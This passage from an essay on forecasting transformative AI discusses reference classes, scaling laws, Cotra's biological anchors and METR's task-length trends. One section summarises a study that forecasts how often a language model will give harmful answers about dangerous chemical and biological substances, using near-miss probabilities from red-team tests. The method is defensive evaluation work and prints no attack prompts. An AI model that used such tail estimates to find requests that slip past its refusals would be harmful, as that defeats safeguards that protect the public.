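A forecaster without a reference class might still calculate a probability from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory connects technical progress and government policy to a catastrophe from AI.

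That leaves the forecaster's judgment, and judgments vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median among forecasters with excellent records was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even after months of trying to persuade one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor show why a good track record, normally a reason to trust a forecaster, is not enough for very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. The Brier score penalizes a forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 1% forecast for an event that doesn't happen therefore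 gets a penalty of only 0.0001. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of the better forecaster having the better score. Under a common logarithmic score, it would take around a hundred million.

They object to governments using these probabilities to justify costly restrictions, because a government owes the people it restricts an explanation they could accept. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to forecasts of milestones such as benchmark results.

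Part of this argument is weaker for the arrival of transformative AI, because estimates of 5% or 50% are not tiny. If a forecaster gives probabilities like these to many events and is badly wrong, their track record will eventually show it. The reference-class problem remains, however. Davidson's reference classes gave first-trial chances from 1/3,000 to 1/50, a sixtyfold range, and he chose among them by judgment.

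### Why forecasters still give numbers

Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She pointed out that people who refuse to state probabilities still make claims about the future in words such as "negligible", which readers understand very differently. A number can also show how opinion changes. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. During those weeks, newspapers published confident articles on both sides, which a reader would have found hard to combine.

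This is a good argument for stating probabilities, but the example had advantages that forecasts of transformative AI lack. Russia had invaded neighbours before, its troop movements were visible, and the question had an answer within three months.

In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities to unique events. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin we suspect is biased if we have no idea which way. We know much more about the fair coin, but he thinks the same number can be used for both, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes and anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask. He adds that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people who object to that figure do so because they know something,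 such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

The first point seems right, and a forecaster who says 10% can add that little evidence supports the figure. The 50% rule is harder to defend because it gives conflicting answers to related questions. If we know nothing about AGI, the rule gives a 50% chance that it arrives within a year and also a 50% chance that it arrives within a century. Both can be true only if AGI has no chance of arriving in the other 99 years. Laplace's prior has the same problem, so a forecaster needs some knowledge of how long such projects take.

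Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, but they deny that the existing estimates are good enough for policy. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published their essay, asked how they could know this if the future is so uncertain. The essay puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. A person could accept that principle about government and still agree with Karnofsky about how likely transformative AI is.

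A range as wide as 1% to 18% can still help with some decisions. For example, planning for a possible emergency may be worthwhile at either end of the range. A decision that makes sense at 18% but not at 1% requires better evidence than these methods provide.

### Rare failures of language models

Forecasters can estimate the chance of an event that has never happened much better when they can measure its near misses. A language model may refuse all 1,000 harmful requests in a company's test. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to get more information from the same test.

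A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a request on one attempt and comply on another. Jones and colleagues measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour on a single attempt. This can be one in a million for one request and one in a hundred for another, even if neither produced the behaviour in the test. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability is usually greater in a larger set of requests.

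Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, describes how the worst case grows. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assumed one of them, the Gumbel shape, for the score

score = −ln(−ln(elicitation probability))

With this shape, the score of the worst request in a set of *n* rises along a straight line when we plot it against the logarithm of *n*. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. In an invented example, each tenfold increase in requests halves −ln(elicitation probability):

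| Requests | −ln(probability) for the worst | Chance that the worst succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly show no failures, yet the trend in the near misses gives warning of trouble at 100,000.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then compared forecasts made from small samples with the results from much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten. The average error on the logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed badly. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve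 to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any useful answer. In a smaller test that sampled full answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

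The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test, while companies handle billions. On a logarithmic plot, a billion requests is six powers of ten beyond a test of 1,000, twice as far as any forecast that Jones and colleagues checked, though they think reaching that scale would take only slightly more extrapolation. When they used the method to choose between two models for generating attacks, it tended to overestimate the danger, and the error grew as the forecasts extrapolated further.

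The method also assumes that the requests in the test and in later use come from the same distribution. This may hold for a while if the test uses recent requests from real users. But people who want harmful answers change their approach when one fails, and they share the approaches that work. The fitted line estimates how often old kinds of request will succeed by luck, but it doesn't cover kinds that nobody had thought of when the company ran its test.

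## Extrapolating from computing power

Davidson's priors leave out almost all the evidence about AI systems themselves. Karnofsky wanted to use that evidence, but because there was no agreed measure of AI's abilities, he preferred to project inputs such as the size and cost of models. He had often heard one AI researcher call a new result huge while another called it a minor advance. Tracking abilities might also give little warning, because if AI systems matched the brains of insects first, then mice, then monkeys, none would do the work of a ten-year-old until shortly before one could do the work of a scientist.

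Climatologists also project an input. To forecast temperatures in 2100, they project greenhouse gas emissions instead of extending the recent rise in temperature. They know from physics roughly how much warming a given amount of gas causes. AI forecasters need a comparable link between computing power, or compute, and what AI can do.

### Scaling laws

The best-documented link is between computing power and how well language models predict text. A language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually follow. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%, and a model with a loss of 1.7 gives it about 18%. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. Training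 a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, the unit in which researchers count compute.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that when compute *C* is the only limit, and is divided well between model size and text,

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

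where *C*₀ is a constant. This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, here 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. A power law makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and this one stayed straight over eight powers of ten.

It can't stay straight forever, because the formula lets the loss approach zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version with a floor:

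loss = floor + A / C^α

When the loss is far above the floor, the two formulas are hard to tell apart, just as an early logistic curve looks exponential. The slope can also differ between experimental regimes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

Kaplan and colleagues calculated where their own laws would have to break down. They recommended adding training text slowly as compute grew, but another of their laws limited how low the loss could go with a given amount of text. Beyond about 9 × 10²³ operations, the loss they predicted from compute would fall below that limit, though this figure could be ten times too high or too low.

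### A slope that was too steep

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is the amount of compute. Developers relied on this result when they chose the sizes of GPT-3 and several later models.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and got a different answer. In one of their three methods, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. For every budget, the loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and they took the size with the lowest loss as the best. They fitted a power law relating the best size to compute and got an exponent of 0.49. The other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.46, so they concluded that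 model size and training text should grow about equally fast.

The two exponents imply similar model sizes for small increases in compute but very different sizes for large ones. If compute grows a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.73 makes the best model about 155 times larger, while an exponent of 0.5 makes it only 32 times larger. If the second exponent is right, the first model is nearly five times too large and is trained on only about a fifth of the text it should be, because the text grows 6.5-fold instead of 32-fold.

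Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law at the compute budget of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. This was about 190 times the largest of their nine budgets. Their law implied that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on over four times as much text, would do better. They trained this model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The result shows that following the older law wasted compute at this scale, though one comparison can't confirm an exponent. Training on more text also removes most of the conflict that Kaplan and colleagues found between their own laws. If text grows in proportion to C^0.5, their law for text allows the loss to fall almost as fast as their law for compute predicts.

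Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually reduce it gradually during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, however short. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They reproduced the older method, then corrected it one step at a time. The table gives their results on a large collection of web text.

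| Method | Exponent | Growth in best size if compute grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.835 | 320 times |
| Also counting the compute used by the last layer | 0.706 | 131 times |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 64 times |
| Also tuning other training settings to each model's size | 0.497 | 31 times |

The exponent in the first row is higher than Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73 because they had partly corrected theirs for one of these settings. Their uncorrected exponent was 0.88.

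Each of these mistakes mattered most for the smallest models. The omitted last layer accounts for about 10% of the computation in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. The warm-up, an opening stage in which the learning rate rises, took about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, so small models had to train for longer than was efficient to get through it. This made the best amount of text look too large at low budgets, so it seemed to grow too slowly as compute increased. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Some later accounts, including *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still trace the error to measurements from early in training.

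The error didn't show up in the fit. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 method, a straight line accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the best sizes, even though errors at one end of the data had made its slope about two thirds too steep. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data behind the revised law and found that one of the three published fits didn't describe them well. But other researchers have since reproduced the main result, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

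Developers no longer follow the revised law closely, for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. According to the law, training on about 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the loss for a fixed training budget. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, and a small Llama 3 model released in 2024 was trained on about 1,875. A small model costs less to run, so a company that expects many users may prefer to spend extra on its training. A forecaster who used the law in 2022 to predict the size of later models would have been wrong, because companies were no longer minimizing training cost alone.

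### From loss to tasks

Extrapolations of loss have been accurate when researchers got the details of training right. But a forecaster also needs to know what a model with a given loss can do. Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability.

On some tasks, plotting the score against a transformed version of the loss gives a straight line. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how common this is. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed near chance and then improved suddenly.

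The pattern also depended on how researchers ran the test. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean line in another, which differed in the number of answer choices and in other ways. The text used to measure the loss mattered too. When researchers compared two collections of training text, which one seemed better on a reading test depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or computer code.

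These results come from only two research projects, and Lourie and colleagues think better methods might make task performance more predictable. Some of the irregularity also came from looking at too narrow a range of losses. A reading test showed no trend in one study but did show one in the other, whose models covered a wider range. Even so, a forecaster can't assume that a task follows a simple law without checking it first.

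The sudden improvements have caused the most argument. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, on which small models score near chance and larger ones do well. If abilities appear this way, researchers can't foresee them by testing small models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that a sudden jump can come from how researchers score the task. Suppose a model must give a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right independently, its accuracy per digit and its score on the whole answer compare as follows.

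| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who recorded only complete answers would see almost no progress and then a leap, but recording digits would show them steady progress and let them calculate roughly when complete answers would become common.

This explanation works only where researchers can find a measure that improves gradually. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent". The question was still open when Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) judged in *From AGI to ASI*, a survey written mostly at Google DeepMind, that at least some apparent jumps might be artefacts of measurement. A jump that disappears under another measure can still matter to a forecaster, because a program that gets 90% of its steps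 right may be useless for a job that needs all of them. It also isn't always clear in advance which gradual measure to watch.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a change in how developers use compute. Until recently, most of it went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training stages, in which models often practise on artificial tasks and receive rewards for success, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. Models also use more compute to reason at length while answering. The laws of 2020 and 2022 describe only pretraining loss, so they now cover less of what determines a model's abilities.

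### Cotra's biological anchors

Scaling laws don't indicate how much compute transformative AI would need. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate this amount. The human brain proves that a physical system can do the work of a scientist, so she asked how much computation had gone into producing the brain.

She started with an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. A common figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second, though estimates vary widely. She then used six hypotheses about training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists them in a guide to her report.

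| Anchor | What training would require |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation of one brain from birth to age 32 |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes |
| Neural network, in three versions | A model that computes about as much per second as a brain, with the amount of training data taken from scaling laws |

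Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so the lifetime anchor starts from about 10²⁴ operations. Evolution involved far more brains over far more time, and its total could be as high as about 10⁴⁵. The anchors therefore span up to 21 powers of ten.

The three neural-network versions differ in their effective horizon, which is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word and might be years for running a company. Suppose a model computes 10¹⁵ operations a second and needs 10¹⁴ pieces of training data, a figure invented for this example. Training then takes 10²⁹ operations with a horizon of one second, 10³⁴ with a horizon of one day (about 10⁵ seconds), and more than 10³⁶ with a horizon of one year.

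Cotra gave these three versions 65% of the weight. She reserved 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low, and divided the rest among the other anchors. This produced a probability distribution over how much compute would be enough with 2020 methods.

The other half of her model projected when somebody could afford it, using three trends. Compute gets cheaper, companies spend more on it, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a given result. Researchers often multiply these into a single quantity, effective compute. If a developer can buy three times as much compute as last year and each operation achieves twice as much, effective compute has grown sixfold.

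Combining the two halves gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors*. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040.

### Does the brain set the price?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared Cotra's method with an earlier failed forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. Extending the trend in computing power, he predicted that supercomputers would reach that level by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

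Yudkowsky explained the failure by separating three factors. Only the supply of compute follows a smooth curve. The growth of knowledge about how to build intelligence is much harder to measure, and almost nobody knows how much compute a given level of knowledge would require. A forecast can therefore be wrong by decades even if it predicts the supply of compute exactly.

Yudkowsky also argued that the brain is a poor guide to what a machine would need. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to run a vast number of slow steps in parallel. A chip can run billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by taking the operations in turn, but a parallel machine can't generally do the reverse, since some steps have to wait for the results of others. Some tasks that take a brain a great deal of computation should take a chip very little.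 He added that the brain uses about half a million times more energy for its computation than physics requires. He was confident that someone who understood intelligence well could build a mind as powerful as a human one with less computation.

Karnofsky defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the report useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might come. If a wasteful method would work with enough compute, transformative AI should arrive by the time someone can afford that method, and a more efficient method would only make it arrive sooner. On this reading, the argument about the brain's inefficiency supports the limit, because it implies that less compute might be enough.

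This answers much of the objection, but a latest plausible date is much less informative than a median, and the report had given a median of 2052. Even that date depends on the assumption that known methods would succeed with enough compute and data. The assumption needs its own evidence, because in 2008 people had a machine of the size Moravec thought necessary and didn't know what to run on it. Yudkowsky also expected people to find a better approach long before the 2050s if the existing one was going to take that long.

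### The growth rates since 2020

Nobody can yet check Cotra's threshold, but her projected inputs can be compared with later data. Alexander does this in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a 2025 review by John Crox and estimates from Epoch AI. Cotra, and Davidson in a 2023 version of the model, were close on how fast spending would grow and the price of compute would fall. They didn't account for training runs getting longer, which made compute grow somewhat faster. Their large error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, when Epoch AI estimates that it tripled each year. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the projected 3.6-fold.

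A simplified version of the model shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020. If transformative AI needs 10³⁵, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10¹². At 3.6-fold a year this takes 21.6 years, until about 2042. At 10.7-fold it takes 11.7 years, until about 2032. Making the requirement a thousand times higher delays the date by 5.4 years at the slower rate and 2.9 at the faster one. The growth rate had more influence on the date than the strange anchors that critics had concentrated on. Alexander notes that removing all the anchors except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed the estimate.

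Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that label photographs. They found that a 2019 program needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a 2012 program, to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimize a system that nobody has built. Later work found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Her caution was sensible, but her evidence came mainly from one narrow reference class.

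The blogger Nostalgebraist had partly anticipated the problem, complaining that the model was mostly a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and that its forecast of algorithmic progress also had very little support. Marius Hobbhahn thought the model overconfident because it gave fixed values to uncertain quantities such as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Using a distribution for that rate would have spread the forecast dates more widely and made early dates more probable.

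When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date moved to 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging because it agrees with what many forecasters now expect. But the agreement is weak evidence, since those forecasters have seen the same rapid progress and may reason in similar ways. The record supports Cotra's assumption that AI would improve mainly through more compute and steadily better algorithms, but it can't yet support the threshold.

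The growth rates are uncertain too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year compute per dollar improves 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become 3 times more efficient. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. Another estimate they cite puts algorithmic progress at 6-fold a year. Over ten years, the difference between 3-fold and 6-fold annual progress compounds to a factor of about 1,000.

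### Reasoning from the difficulty of tasks

After projecting inputs, a forecaster still has to predict which abilities they will produce. One way is to assume that AI will get better at things similar to what it does now. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that this is reasonable for tasks AI can already do with some competence but very unreliable for tasks it can't do at all.

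His evidence is a series of past mistakes. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over tasks for which a programmer could specify the rules, but neural networks then learned many tasks whose rules nobody had written down. Later in the decade, when the leading systems mostly classified and predicted, economists described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap and didn't foresee systems that write and draw. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's abilities included neither programming nor mathematics.

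Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated this mistake in 2024. Acemoglu took estimates that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. He assumed that automating each task would cut its cost by about 15%, which would raise output by roughly 0.7% over ten years. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for slightly better versions of existing language models, but objects that systems ten years later will probably do things that no existing system can.

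For those tasks, he starts from what the brain needs. A neural network should be able to match a human at a cognitive task if it has

1. about 10¹⁵ operations a second while running;
2. about 10²⁴ operations for training;
3. a learning algorithm as good as the brain's;
4. as much training data as a person takes in while learning.

Developers can already meet every condition except the third for most tasks. The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations in about 2023. Since the resulting systems still fall short of people in many ways, Erdil infers that their algorithms are worse than the brain's.

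Erdil then estimates how long the search for a better algorithm might take. Evolution found one, and he estimates that it had at most 10⁴⁵ operations available. AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total by 2025. If they had used 10³⁰, the search could end anywhere in the remaining 15 powers of ten. Erdil gives each power of ten the same probability and expects total compute to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That growth covers 3 of the 15, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true chance is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

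The argument about existing abilities is strong, and is an instance of Jackson's point about lobsters. The record contains only tasks that one kind of AI could do, and a new kind may not share its limits. The 10% estimate is much weaker, because it depends on giving equal probability to each power of ten of compute. If Erdil had instead given equal probability to equal amounts of compute, the chance by 2030 would have been about one in a trillion. A logarithmic scale seems far more sensible for a search of unknown difficulty, but that is a judgment about research and doesn't follow from the facts about the brain. The estimate also uses compute to measure progress in finding algorithms, although a researcher's idea may take very little compute.

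### Obstacles to further growth

A forecaster who accepts the growth rates still has to ask what could stop the growth. Genewein and colleagues examine this question for the period after AGI, when AI might advance from human level to superintelligence. They describe superintelligence as more capable than large organizations of people, and discuss four routes to it: further scaling, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI research. Developers could follow all four at once.

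Scaling has the longest record to extrapolate. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Developers may run out of high-quality human text later this decade, which would be an obstacle to further scaling. They can train models on text written by other models, but today this can make the models worse. Data from simulations and from AI systems' own attempts at tasks might make up for the shortage. Scaling also depends on investment, energy and materials, none of which can increase 2.5-fold a year indefinitely.

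The other routes offer much less to extrapolate. Genewein and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to predict what a truly new kind of algorithm would do, and note that scientists have a poor understanding of how large groups of interacting agents behave. If AI speeds up its own development, growth could become hyperbolic for a while or soon run into limits, and there is no earlier case to fit a curve to.

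Some forecasts rely on only part of the trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if investment stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving, the cost of running a given AI workload would still fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. This extrapolation could fail if either hardware or algorithms improve more slowly, but it doesn't require guessing a threshold, because existing systems already do the work.

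Forecasting new abilities requires that guess. If effective compute grows tenfold a year for ten more years, it will increase ten-billionfold. That would yield only ten equal gains in ability if each takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, but a ten-billionfold gain if ability grows in proportion to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues don't say where between these extremes the truth lies. They recommend a method from 2025 called benchmark stitching, which uses overlapping test results to place many models and tests on one scale. The method partly supplies the vertical axis that Karnofsky couldn't define.

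## The trend in the length of tasks AI can do

Benchmark stitching produces a scale with arbitrary units, so a system's score doesn't show what the system could do for an employer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, instead measures ability in hours of human work. A system's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes on half its attempts. This horizon has grown from about two seconds in 2019 to more than half a day in 2026. Forecasters can extend the trend to tasks that take a person a month or a year, which are closer to a scientist's work than any task in the present data.

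### From human times to a trend line

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in 2025. The current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as answering a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes a programmer about eight hours.

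Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR collects its data. METR times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts in total, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two engineers need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI system then attempts the same tasks several times on its own, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the AI takes.

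METR next fits a logistic curve to each system's results, where *p* is the chance of success:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(task length)

The number *a* is higher for more capable systems, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon, *p* is one half and the left side is zero, so the logarithm of the task length is a/b. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the systems of early 2025 succeeded nearly always at tasks that take people less than 4 minutes, but less than 10% of the time at tasks that take people more than about 4 hours.

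Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates and fits a straight line. The earlier steps don't use the release dates, so nothing in the method forces the horizons to rise exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian criticize other parts of the method but don't dispute that the rise is exponential.

The table gives rounded values, mostly from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

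| System | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew about 5,400-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-5. This is 12.4 doublings in six and a half years, or about one every 190 days.

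### The ceiling of the test

The last two values in the table are much less certain than the others. To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that a system can do and some that it can't, and METR's longest tasks take people only about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence about where its limit was. METR's confidence interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

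METR's progress report for February 2026 already called the set of tasks "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. The chart ends in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Longer tasks would extend it, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt its tasks, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do one.

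Smaller changes in the method have also moved the trend. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced part of its task set, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two versions measure slightly different trends. In March it corrected a modelling error, and this lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%.

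### A working month and a working year

In METR's January 2026 table, the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do depends on where the fit begins. It is 196.5 days for all the leading systems since 2019, 130.8 days for those since 2023, and 88.6 days for those since 2024. The same table lists a task length of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

A working month of 167 hours is 31 times as long as 320 minutes. Reaching it takes just under five doublings, since 2⁵ is 32. A working year of 2,000 hours is 375 times as long, and reaching it takes 8.6 doublings. Multiplying by each doubling time and counting from November 2025 gives these dates:

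| Fit begins | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |

This illustrates the method and is not a forecast. The choice of which years to use, which the engineer also faced with her bicycles, moves the date for tasks that take a working year by more than two and a half years. The starting value matters much less. If 320 minutes is 20% too high, every date moves later by a third of a doubling time, or one to two months.

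The fastest rate is estimated from the shortest record, about two years of systems since 2024. The forecast of when AI will do tasks that take a person a working year extends another two years beyond that record. In Farmer and Lafond's formula for errors in forecasting technological costs, when a forecast extends as far ahead as the data extend back, misjudging the growth rate causes as much error as all the new shocks together.

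### A curve that levels off

Curves other than a straight line on the logarithmic scale also fit the data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the growth over time in the horizons of 15 leading systems up to November 2025. Its squared error was about a twelfth of the exponential curve's. The fitted turning point, where growth stops accelerating, was 6 June 2025, although METR had reported that a logistic curve put it far in the future.

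Part of the disagreement comes from how each analysis measures error. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so a factor-of-two error counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons themselves. On that scale, a factor-of-two error is a few seconds for GPT-2 and an hour or more for GPT-5, so the last few systems determine almost the whole curve. Ge and colleagues accept that this makes their comparison with METR's exponential unfair.

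Results from later systems are evidence against this curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5, released two months after the fitted turning point, had a horizon of about three hours, so a curve that passes near that result would level off at six hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. That result alone was weak evidence against the curve, because the lower end of its interval is 5 hours, but Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours.

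Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to reject. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the training in step-by-step reasoning that began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In their account, the first technology was already levelling off when the second started to improve quickly, and the product of the two curves looked exponential. They prove that a simplified version with any number of evenly spaced technologies keeps growing until the last technology passes its turning point, then levels off.

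Fitted to METR's data, this model puts the turning point for the underlying language model in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Its curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. METR's chart ends two months too early to show which curve is right. AI systems have continued to improve on other measures since July, which makes an immediate plateau less likely, but those measures don't track task length in hours.

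The paper describes continued exponential growth as plausible and offers its model as an alternative, without claiming to make a rigorous forecast. Its most useful point is that if each technology eventually levels off, extending the exponential for five years assumes that developers will keep finding new ones as productive as reasoning. They found several in the past decade, but how well the curve fits the data is no evidence of whether research will produce the next one in time.

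### A curve that steepens

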